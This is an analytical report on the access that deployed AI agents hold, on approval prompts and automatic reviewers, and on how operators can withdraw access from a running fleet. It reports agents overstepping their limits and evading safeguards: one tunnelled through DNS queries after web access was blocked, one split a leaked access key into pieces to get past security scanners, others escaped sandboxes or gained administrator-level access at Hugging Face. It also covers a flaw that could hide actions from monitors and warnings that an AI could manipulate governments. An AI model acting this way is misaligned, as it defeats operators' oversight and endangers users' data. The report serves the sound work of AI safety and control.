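General-purpose tools work in open environments, such as the whole web or a computer's desktop, rather than with a single service. Microsoft's Playwright server, for example, lets an agent operate a web browser. Tools for controlling browsers and computers drove most of the rise in action tools, and 94 percent of downloads of general-purpose tools were for tools that can act.

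General-purpose tools make the damage term $d$ harder to estimate. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious worst case, but an agent with a browser can use any site where its owner is logged in. Stein points out that the same browser tool can download a necessary file or malware. An operator that approves tools by name therefore learns little about what a general-purpose tool will do.

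The 65 percent figure depends partly on Stein's method, which counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server offers two tools for reading and eight for acting, one installation adds eight to the action total, even if the agent only reads. Action tools make up 36 percent of the published tools when each tool counts once, so the higher figure reflects which servers developers install and how many tools those servers contain.

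The number of payment servers grew 34-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, while the number of public tools grew 36-fold, from about 4,900 to 177,000. Payment servers therefore don't seem to have become a larger share of what is available, although the comparison is rough because it compares servers with tools. Their absolute number still matters because many of them handle cryptocurrency, and a mistaken cryptocurrency transfer often can't be reversed.

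Most action tools support work with moderate stakes, such as administering computer systems. Servers mainly for software development and other IT work accounted for 90 percent of downloads. Stein found few official tools for high-stakes work outside finance, but companies may have private tools that the study could not count.

### What agents do with their access

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's API. Claude assessed each call from its context. About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible.

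Even a small share of calls can add up to many irreversible actions. If these actions were spread evenly, an agent that made 200 calls would take 1.6 irreversible actions on average. Most would be harmless, since an ordinary email to a customer counts as irreversible. But an operator who wanted a person to check each one would need to interrupt most long sessions.

The figure for human involvement is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Involvement fell from 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on the most complex. The figure for safeguards could be too high or too low, because a customer may have controls that Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and it suspects that many of the riskiest calls, including apparent thefts of data, were security tests.

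The same study followed whole sessions in Claude Code, where Anthropic can see an agent's work from start to finish. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with 750 sessions. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from users discovering the setting that turns those requests off.

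Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible for programming, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much. A user watching for those problems may not notice a dangerous command in time; in the case Jarmak cites, an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds.

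Companies that connect agents to other software have published more recent figures. Composio's *Agents @ Work* (2026) covers a sample of requests that agents made to apps through Composio's service in the week to 18 November. Of these requests, 93 percent read data, 2.6 percent created it, 2.6 percent updated it and 2 percent deleted it. The balance varied by job. Customer support agents made 1.8 reads for every write, email agents made 44 and calendar agents made 108.

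Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, reports a much higher share of writes. Nearly a third of the calls through its MCP server write something, and the server handles more than five million calls every working day, which would be roughly 1.6 million changes a day. The type of work explains only part of the gap, because agents working on code and software issues through Composio still made six reads for every write. Both companies sell these connections, and Atlassian presents the high share of writes as a reason to use its product.

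A fleet can be unsafe even if most of its actions only read data, since the agents got through Hugging Face mostly by reading credentials.

### Downloads, calls and sessions are not instances

None of these studies measured the share of agents with a given kind of access. Suppose two companies each run 100 agents that make 100 requests a day. In the first company, every agent makes 93 reads and 7 writes. In the second, 93 agents can only read, and the other 7 make only writes. Writes would make up 7 percent of the logged requests at both companies, but all 100 agents at the first have permission to write, compared with 7 at the second. A flaw shared by all the agents could therefore lead 100 of them to write harmful changes at the first company, but only 7 at the second.

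| Evidence | What it counts | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Stein | Installations of tool packages | How many agents use a tool, or whether any do |
| Anthropic, API sample | Individual tool calls | Which calls came from the same agent |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Sessions and turns | What access agents hold in other products |
| Composio and Atlassian | Requests to connected apps | Whether an agent that only read could also write |

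A single download can serve thousands of instances if a company copies the software internally, or none if a developer tries the tool once and forgets it. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are piloting, not what companies use every day. The counts also omit many remote servers, which need no download.

Sampling individual calls creates a different bias, toward agents that make many calls. An agent that edits a file 150 times counts 150 times as much in Anthropic's sample as one that makes a single bank transfer. Anthropic runs the model but has no reliable way to link API calls into sessions, so it can't count how many of its customers' agents hold each kind of access.

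There appears to be no public count of how many agent instances hold each kind of access. A company could count its own fleet using records like those Dutta and Moharir propose, but an estimate for all deployed agents would require many companies to share such records in a common format. The evidence so far suggests only that developers increasingly install tools that can change things, while agents in many everyday jobs still use most of their tool calls to read information.

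### Why users stop reading approval prompts

People give agents more access mainly because it makes the agents more useful. In Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), a longtime cybersecurity reporter describes having been wary of giving agents access to files, a browser and apps. A month after starting to use Codex and Claude Code for everyday work, the reporter had them filing expense reports, sorting email and making hair appointments. Most of these tasks require access to the mailbox or the browser.

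Agents also help create new access. Among newly published MCP servers, the share with clear signs of AI assistance rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026, according to Stein. An agent can grant more access than its user wanted. At Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control, but an automatic check blocked the change.

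The traditional way to limit an agent's access is to ask the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the original default, in which Claude Code asked before every file write and shell command. In principle this limits the damage an agent can do, but users approve almost every request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97 percent of permission prompts, compared with the 93 percent Anthropic had reported earlier. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they object when a decision seems worth their attention. They may be approving permission prompts without reading them, though the high acceptance rate could also mean that nearly all the requests are safe.

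Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

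The testers worked in a special environment where nothing of their own was at risk, so developers may be more careful on real projects. But the testers paid less attention as they saw more prompts, and a working developer may see hundreds in a day.

Many users remove the prompts altogether. As of June 2026, about 5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent allowed a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same power. The share of users with a standing shell rule of any kind was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

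That 25 percent, the share of sessions run without prompts, is the closest published figure to an access share, although it covers only one product. It overstates the danger in some cases, because a user may skip the prompts inside a virtual machine or a container. The figure would be much less worrying if most of those sessions ran where the agent could not reach anything valuable, but Anthropic does not give that breakdown.

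### Automatic checks in place of prompts

Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI have responded by letting a model approve actions instead of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without review. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a second model for approval. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it. After the second model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

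Manual approval let through 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands from the tester study, almost eight times the 11 percent that auto mode let through. But if agents attempted eight times as many dangerous commands under auto mode because they worked unattended for longer, about as many would get through as under manual approval.

Results from real use are less clear. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This suggests that auto mode is safer, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect because it covers only flagged sessions and people who chose auto mode may have given Claude different work.

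When Anthropic first described auto mode, it said that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For instance, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

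Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded an average of only 0.09 percent of the time against the latest models, so the result is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the automatic check's effectiveness.

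Willison would like to believe that Anthropic has solved this problem but wants more independent confirmation. The test's size is also a reason for caution. Even if all 720 attempts had been independent, a true success rate of 0.4 percent could plausibly have produced no successes. At that rate, if 10,000 agents each met one such attack, the attacks would compromise about 40 of them.

Cursor's version, Auto-review, uses a model that can open files before deciding whether to block an action, because a command that runs a script does not show what the script does. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that it blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews. The agent can often find a safer route after a block, so only about 7 percent of chats interrupt the user. Previously, some of Cursor's business customers had about 40 percent of actions blocked. These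 figures measure convenience, and Gomes and McPeak do not give a rate for dangerous actions that get through.

OpenAI gives Codex a similar reviewer, which approves or rejects the agent's requests to act outside its sandbox. In a sample of OpenAI's internal use from March 2026, it approved 99.1 percent of these requests. Including actions that stayed inside the sandbox, the approval rate was 99.93 percent, according to OpenAI. If every action inside the sandbox went ahead, these rates imply that about 8 percent of actions needed review.

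OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature that replaces the person who approves an agent's actions with an automatic reviewer. It calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the feature does not turn on the network or open more folders. The sandbox's standing limits do stay the same, but an automatic reviewer can authorise hundreds of actions while the user is asleep, so the agent can affect far more before a person has to decide anything. Whether the swap makes the agent more dangerous depends on how often the automatic reviewer errs compared with the person it replaces.

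Switching to automatic review adds a check for users who previously skipped all prompts, but it may remove one for users who read every prompt carefully. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for these careful users, though the tester study suggests there are few of them.

### Default settings and standing permissions

Most of these changes reach users through default settings. Anthropic launched auto mode as an option in March 2026 and on 14 August made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In late October, Anthropic began extending the default to most Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Cursor has also made Auto-review the default for new users.

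Some defaults remain stricter. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law start with manual approval. Recent versions of Claude Code also start with it when another program runs them with no person present. Nobody can then answer a prompt, so Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the operator has set up a way to grant it. This matters particularly for large fleets, where most instances are likely to run without individual supervision. Codex also keeps network access off by default, as the sandbox comparison showed.

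An agent's access can widen through a default setting that affects millions of people at once, or through one user's click. In September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, make purchases and sell things for its owner. Mint reports that Muse that month accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb later realised that he had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission, though he had expected it to keep asking him about individual offers.

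Meta said that Muse had not breached any privacy controls and that it would make the permission prompt clearer. Meta seems to be right about what Robb had granted, since the setting allowed the agent to act without asking. But Robb had not realized that one click would approve both the immediate action and every later action of the same kind, including some he had not thought of.

Isolation would not have helped Robb. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. A separate system controls its access to the internet. Neither measure can distinguish a sale the owner wants from one the owner doesn't, because both sales use the same permitted connection. A price limit or a separate approval for sharing an address would have been more useful.

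TechCentral's *Meta's new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse despite internal concerns about how the agent handled access to sensitive personal data. Staff had reported that Muse got around some of its restrictions and exposed users' photos. Those reports describe access beyond what users had granted. Robb's case shows that users can also grant more access than they realise.

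### Access and numbers compared

The available figures allow a rough comparison between the growth of access and the growth of agent numbers. Over 16 months, the share of action tools in downloads rose by a factor of 65/27, or about 2.4. The equivalent growth over 12 months is

$$\left(\frac{65}{27}\right)^{12/16}\approx 1.9$$

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools' share of downloads | November 2024 to February 2026 | 1.9-fold |
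| General-purpose tools' share of downloads | November 2024 to February 2026 | 1.2-fold |
| Agent capacity of the AI chips sold to date | Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 4.6-fold |

If download shares tracked access and Epoch AI's capacity estimate tracked the number of agents, the number of agents able to act would have grown about ninefold in a year. More of that growth would have come from a rise in the total number of agents than from wider access. The same would be true of the increase in expected damage, because the damage formula multiplies the two factors.

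The share of action tools also has little room to grow, since it can rise only another 1.5-fold from 65 percent before it reaches 100 percent. At its earlier pace it would have reached that limit in about October 2026, so its growth must slow, and Stein's fitted curve already levels off. The number of agents has no such limit, although chips, electricity and demand constrain it in practice.

This comparison counts against a strong version of the claim about access share, but the evidence behind it is weak. The periods overlap only partly, and capacity measures how many agents the chips could run, not how many agents companies actually run. Other measures of use give different results. Downloads of MCP servers rose from 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026, but the standard was only two months old at the start of that period. The proportion of GitHub projects that show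 signs of coding agent use more than doubled after late 2025, according to Anthropic, but this figure counts projects, not agents.

The breadth of the action tools category is a more serious problem, because it includes both tools that format a document and tools that can empty a bank account. In the example fleet from the damage model, giving administrator credentials to another 1 percent of instances raised expected damage almost elevenfold, yet a change of that size would hardly affect the overall share of action tools. Even if nearly every agent can already edit files, the share with administrator access could still grow many times over.

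Access can also widen without any new tools. When a user turns off approval prompts, the agent keeps the same shell and passwords but can do much more with them before anyone steps in. Stein's data would show no change. A better comparison would count the instances with production credentials, payment rights or open internet access, and how many of those need a person's approval to use that access.

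### The argument over wider access

Anthropic concluded in a February study that users allow agents less autonomy than the models can handle, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Half of all Claude Code turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was steady, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users' trust partly limited how long turns lasted.

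Anthropic also found that Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In a survey cited by Stein, 68 percent of people who deploy agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person had to intervene.

These findings are good evidence that agents could do more useful work unattended, but weaker evidence that wider access would be safe. A model that can work for hours on a programming task may still misjudge which database it is allowed to change. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face were highly capable, which made their access more dangerous. Anthropic's measurements predate its switch to auto mode as the default, so the gap between what models can do and what users allow may have narrowed.

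The AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, instead advises against using agents in the most sensitive areas, namely national security, critical infrastructure and cyber defence. It argues that current models can't reliably separate instructions from the data they read, and that no amount of engineering around the model will fully solve this. It would also rule out any agent that reads untrusted material and can run arbitrary code, which describes most coding agents.

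AI Now and Anthropic agree that approval prompts work badly because tired or hurried people stop reading them. Anthropic concludes that an automatic check should replace most prompts. AI Now treats this weakness as a reason not to give the agent dangerous access, since human approval cannot make up for a flaw in the model.

Much of the disagreement depends on how much damage a single failure can do. Suppose a check lets through one harmful action in every million sessions. Hardly anyone would give up the agent over that if the worst case is a lost afternoon of programming. But if the worst case is a regional power cut, a fleet that runs a million sessions a month would cause one a month on average. AI Now's argument is therefore strongest where $d$ is very large and damage is hard to undo. It is less persuasive for an agent that works on a copy of a project in a sandbox, even though that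 agent may run arbitrary code and read untrusted files.

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Its tester study suggests that this will work only if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously. Users are more willing to reject whole plans, which is encouraging, but they may do so because they dislike the design rather than because they have spotted a danger.

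Anthropic also argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action, since this would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. It prefers a standard based on whether someone can monitor the agent and intervene in time. That standard is reasonable, but it is harder for a regulator to check than whether the agent asks for approval.

After the incidents of summer 2026, AI companies and AISI tightened some kinds of access. OpenAI restricted its research environments, and AISI stopped giving agents internet access by default in its cyber ranges. On 31 August, Anthropic announced tighter controls on its evaluations, including monitoring that can intervene during a run. Most of these measures apply to agents being tested, which often lack the safeguards of commercial products and have caused the worst known incidents.

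For customers' agents, the change has been more mixed. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code about two weeks before that announcement. Auto mode removed most of the prompts, but it also suspends the broadest standing permissions, and Anthropic designed it never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. OpenAI turned on automatic review for its own staff while still requiring Codex to run in a sandbox, so an agent can work longer without a person but still has a firm limit on what it can reach.

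## Withdrawing access from a running fleet

Misbehaving agents keep acting until somebody notices and manages to stop them, so containment is a race. The number of actions the agents can take before the stop is

$$A = n \times r \times (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

Here $n$ is the number of instances with the access, and $r$ is the number of actions each one takes per minute. The time to notice, $t_{\text{notice}}$, runs from the first harmful action to the first alarm. The time to stop, $t_{\text{stop}}$, runs from the alarm until the access is gone, including the time people spend deciding.

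If each of a fleet's 1,000 instances takes 10 actions a minute, the fleet takes 10,000. A total delay of 35 seconds then allows about 5,800 actions, an hour allows 600,000, and 11 days, about as long as OpenAI's agents had outside access in July, allows about 158 million. These figures are upper limits for comparing delays, not estimates of any incident, because real agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish and only some of those with access would misbehave.

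Halving the number of instances with access lowers the ceiling as much as halving the delay. But the formula counts every action equally, and a single action can cause serious damage. The agent in Jarmak's example deleted a production database in nine seconds, which is one or two actions at this pace. A fast stop mainly limits damage that builds up, such as copying an archive or spreading to more machines.

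### Five ways to withdraw access

| Method | Who can do it | How fast | Work it interrupts | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop model output | Whoever runs the model | Within 35 seconds of an order in OpenAI's research systems | Everything the stopped agents were doing | Programs already running, accounts, copied data |
| Cut the network | Whoever runs the machines or their connection | Quickly at one gateway, slower if there are several routes | Downloads, web research, calls to other services | The agent itself, and code running elsewhere |
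| Revoke credentials | The service that issued or accepts them | At once if the service checks each use, otherwise when the token expires | Everyone who shares the credential | Copied data, and any new credentials the agent made |
| Freeze budgets | The account holder or the provider | Almost at once to many hours, depending on the control | Paid calls and new rentals | Machines already running, and other people's accounts |
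| Suspend outside accounts | The outside service | Only after the service learns of the problem | Legitimate use of the same account | Accounts elsewhere, and anything others have downloaded |

An agent can't choose its next action without model output, but programs it has already started may continue. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a research job can keep running after it loses access to the model. If an agent had launched a script to copy files, someone would still have to shut down the script. A stop can also be limited to one session, as with the monitor for long-running agents that OpenAI described in July 2026. It pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.

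An agent can continue local work after its network access is cut, but the cut has to cover every route. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run was trying to identify the writer of a blog post. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* reports that OpenAI had redirected most web traffic to an offline store of pages, so the agent could not open Google, Bing or DuckDuckGo. It then found it could send information out through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It used DNS queries to ask a public chatbot for the capital of France and got the answer "Paris". It sent 18 more questions, 14 of them containing clues from its task, but never identified the writer.

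Cutting network access can interrupt a lot of legitimate work. After the July intrusion, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use internet tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It then assessed the jobs individually before letting them resume. An operator needs a record of what each job can access to pause jobs selectively in this way, and without one it would have to stop them all.

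Revoking a credential also works against code on machines the operator can't reach. In May, a model trying to obtain another team's mathematical proof published a researcher's GitHub access key, split into pieces to get past security scanners, according to Yeniçağ's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekaları DNS protokolü üzerinden internete sızdı*. Ending the model's session would not have disabled that key. Revocation can be slow where services accept signed tokens without checking with the issuer. The agents at Hugging Face obtained tokens that lasted 24 hours.

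Freezing a budget limits growth more than it stops current activity, because machines the agent has already rented may keep running.

An outside service can suspend an account only if it knows something is wrong. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that, in one of the Australian cases, an OpenAI agent entered a health-services portal on 18 June, OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, and it told the government on 10 September. OpenAI took 54 days to notice, and the organisation that could have closed the route was not told for another 30 days.

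None of the five methods recovers information that agents have already sent out. Yeniçağ reports that OpenAI's agents uploaded 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users to outside hosting sites. Most are now gone from those sites, but any copies that people saved would remain.

### OpenAI's 35-second stop

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping jobs in its research infrastructure. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes how it works. Each job receives an identifier when it starts and includes it in every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model on the chips, checks with Control Room before answering. Once Control Room receives an order to stop a job, every engine rejects that job's requests for any model.

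OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers constantly change the code of their own experiments, and a broken experiment might not stop itself. Research jobs use only a few versions of the inference software, which makes the check easier to enforce. OpenAI also searches continuously for engines running without it, since an order would not reach them.

According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output also stops if the Control Room system goes down. An agent therefore can't escape a stop by disabling the system, but an ordinary fault could halt all the research that depends on it.

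After Control Room receives an order, the job can continue for at most 35 seconds. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, attributes the delay to a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that helps the system handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

In the containment formula, the 35 seconds covers just the last part of $t_{\text{stop}}$. Before it starts, a monitoring model or a person must detect the problem and decide to send the order, because Control Room only checks whether a job still has permission to run.

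The 20 September incident, which happened before OpenAI announced Control Room, shows how much the earlier parts matter. The table applies the clock times DonanımHaber reported to the imaginary fleet of 1,000 instances.

| Stage on 20 September | Duration | Ceiling for 1,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
| Outside contact (09:50) to alert (10:02) | 12 minutes | 120,000 actions |
| Alert to human acknowledgement (10:05) | 3 minutes | 30,000 actions |
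| Acknowledgement to stop (12:34) | 149 minutes | 1,490,000 actions |
| Total | 164 minutes | 1,640,000 actions |

Diario TI reports that the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, and that staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone eventually ended it by hand. If a Control Room order had gone out at 10:05, the ceiling would have fallen to about 156,000 actions. An automatic order at 10:02 would have lowered it to about 126,000, nearly all from the 12 minutes before the alert. The real agent sent the chatbot 19 questions, so the ceiling for a fleet is a poor estimate of what a single agent did.

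In the clearest cases, OpenAI has since removed the human decision, and work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Less certain alarms can take longer. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and staff then had up to another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If they used the full hour, the example fleet could take about 606,000 actions before a 35-second stop was complete.

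These deadlines help only if the monitor raises a concern. After the September incident, OpenAI found earlier cases of agents reaching outside services through DNS that its monitoring had rated less severely than it should have. Mediafax reports that some alerts had been misread because the agent didn't get the information it wanted, so the contact looked like a failed attempt. METR and Redwood Research also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the repairs.

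Faster detection also takes more computing power. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

### The pause from 20 September to 1 October

After the DNS incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack the research environment to find other ways out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports escapes from hardened virtual machines.

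OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed on 1 October. It reports finding no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. There may still be more difficult routes, or routes the test agents missed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that frontier training now runs without live internet access. The model from the September incident will not return to training.

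Stopping the models was much quicker than making it safe to restart them. OpenAI lost more research time to the autumn pause than to the brief July rebuild of the package service, but the pause let it look for routes that no agent had yet used in an incident.

### One operator, many customers and downloadable weights

Control Room, which covers only research, works because one company owns the chips, runs the engines and registers the jobs. OpenAI says its customer platform is more centralised and can withdraw models quickly, but Diario TI notes that the company does not say how long this takes.

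When customers run agents through a developer's service, the developer can still cut off the model for every customer, but it can't revoke the customers' database passwords or shut down programs on their machines. Cutting off everyone would also interrupt legitimate work, so the developer has reason to hesitate. Suspending one customer's account is far less disruptive, but the developer must be able to tell whose agents are causing the problem.

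Once a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, are on customers' own computers, each customer has to stop their own copy. Suppose 1,000 customers each run one instance at 10 actions a minute, and all the instances start misbehaving at the same time. Nine hundred customers stop theirs after an hour, 90 take a day and 10 never respond. The first 900 instances can take 540,000 actions and the next 90 can take about 1.3 million. The last 10 can take 144,000 every day. By the end of the first day, the fleet could have taken up to almost 2 million actions, compared with 600,000 if one operator had stopped every instance after an hour.

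Dispersion makes one supplier's configuration mistake less likely to expose every customer, and it prevents the failure of a single control system from halting everyone's work. Customers may also have given their agents very different access. But developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon match the capabilities of its own agents.

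Theft could turn a central fleet into a dispersed one. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and a member of OpenAI's board, argues in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets. If China stole a much more capable system, the companies could no longer slow down, even after seeing their own models go wrong.

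### The time left after a first warning

A change of settings can widen access within days, as when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Suppose a company runs 100,000 instances and 1 percent of them have internet access. If it extends that access to half the fleet, the maximum number of actions connected instances could take during an hour's delay in withdrawing access rises from 600,000 to 30 million. If the company only added hardware, the same 50-fold increase in connected instances would take about two and a half years, even if capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year. One company can expand faster by renting existing chips or moving them from training, but only as far as the supply of chips allows.

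A company can quickly change what a fleet can do by changing its own settings, so someone who watches only chip shipments could miss most of the change. The company can reverse those settings just as quickly, as long as the agents still depend on them. If an agent has copied the model's weights to outside machines, or is using accounts the operator doesn't know about, the time needed to stop the fleet, $t_{\text{stop}}$, has no clear upper limit. An agent with network access and powerful credentials is much closer to escaping the operator's control in this way than one with neither.

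Governments are poorly prepared to act quickly. In November 2026, California's governor released recommendations that would let state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut down their models. The recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The example fleet could then take at most about 29 million actions before a report was due, down from 216 million, but OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face in under 13 hours.

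Cutting the electricity would not be a dependable fallback. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it both quickly and legally. Officials might not know where the system was running, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running when the grid connection failed. Colgan and colleagues consider a shutdown most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, and see going to court as the realistic route if the company refuses. They also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should order a shutdown and neglecting how anyone would carry it out.

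A capable AI system could slow the decision to withdraw its access. Christiano warned in a lecture that an AI system resisting a government could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, the public might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble. No publicly known incident has gone that far. But in September, OpenAI's staff took almost two and a half hours to stop one run, even with no sign that the agent was trying to confuse them.

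An operator can save that time by deciding in advance which warnings will automatically remove access. The main drawback is then false alarms. Pausing 1,000 instances for 30 minutes wastes 500 instance-hours, which is about $500 at the price of a cheap model and $26,500 at the $53 an hour estimated for OpenAI's researchers. It also delays the people waiting for the work. If the fleet kept running, it could take up to 300,000 more actions in those 30 minutes. Pausing will usually be worthwhile for agents with production credentials or open internet access, but an operator could reasonably wait for a person to check a warning about agents that only label emails.
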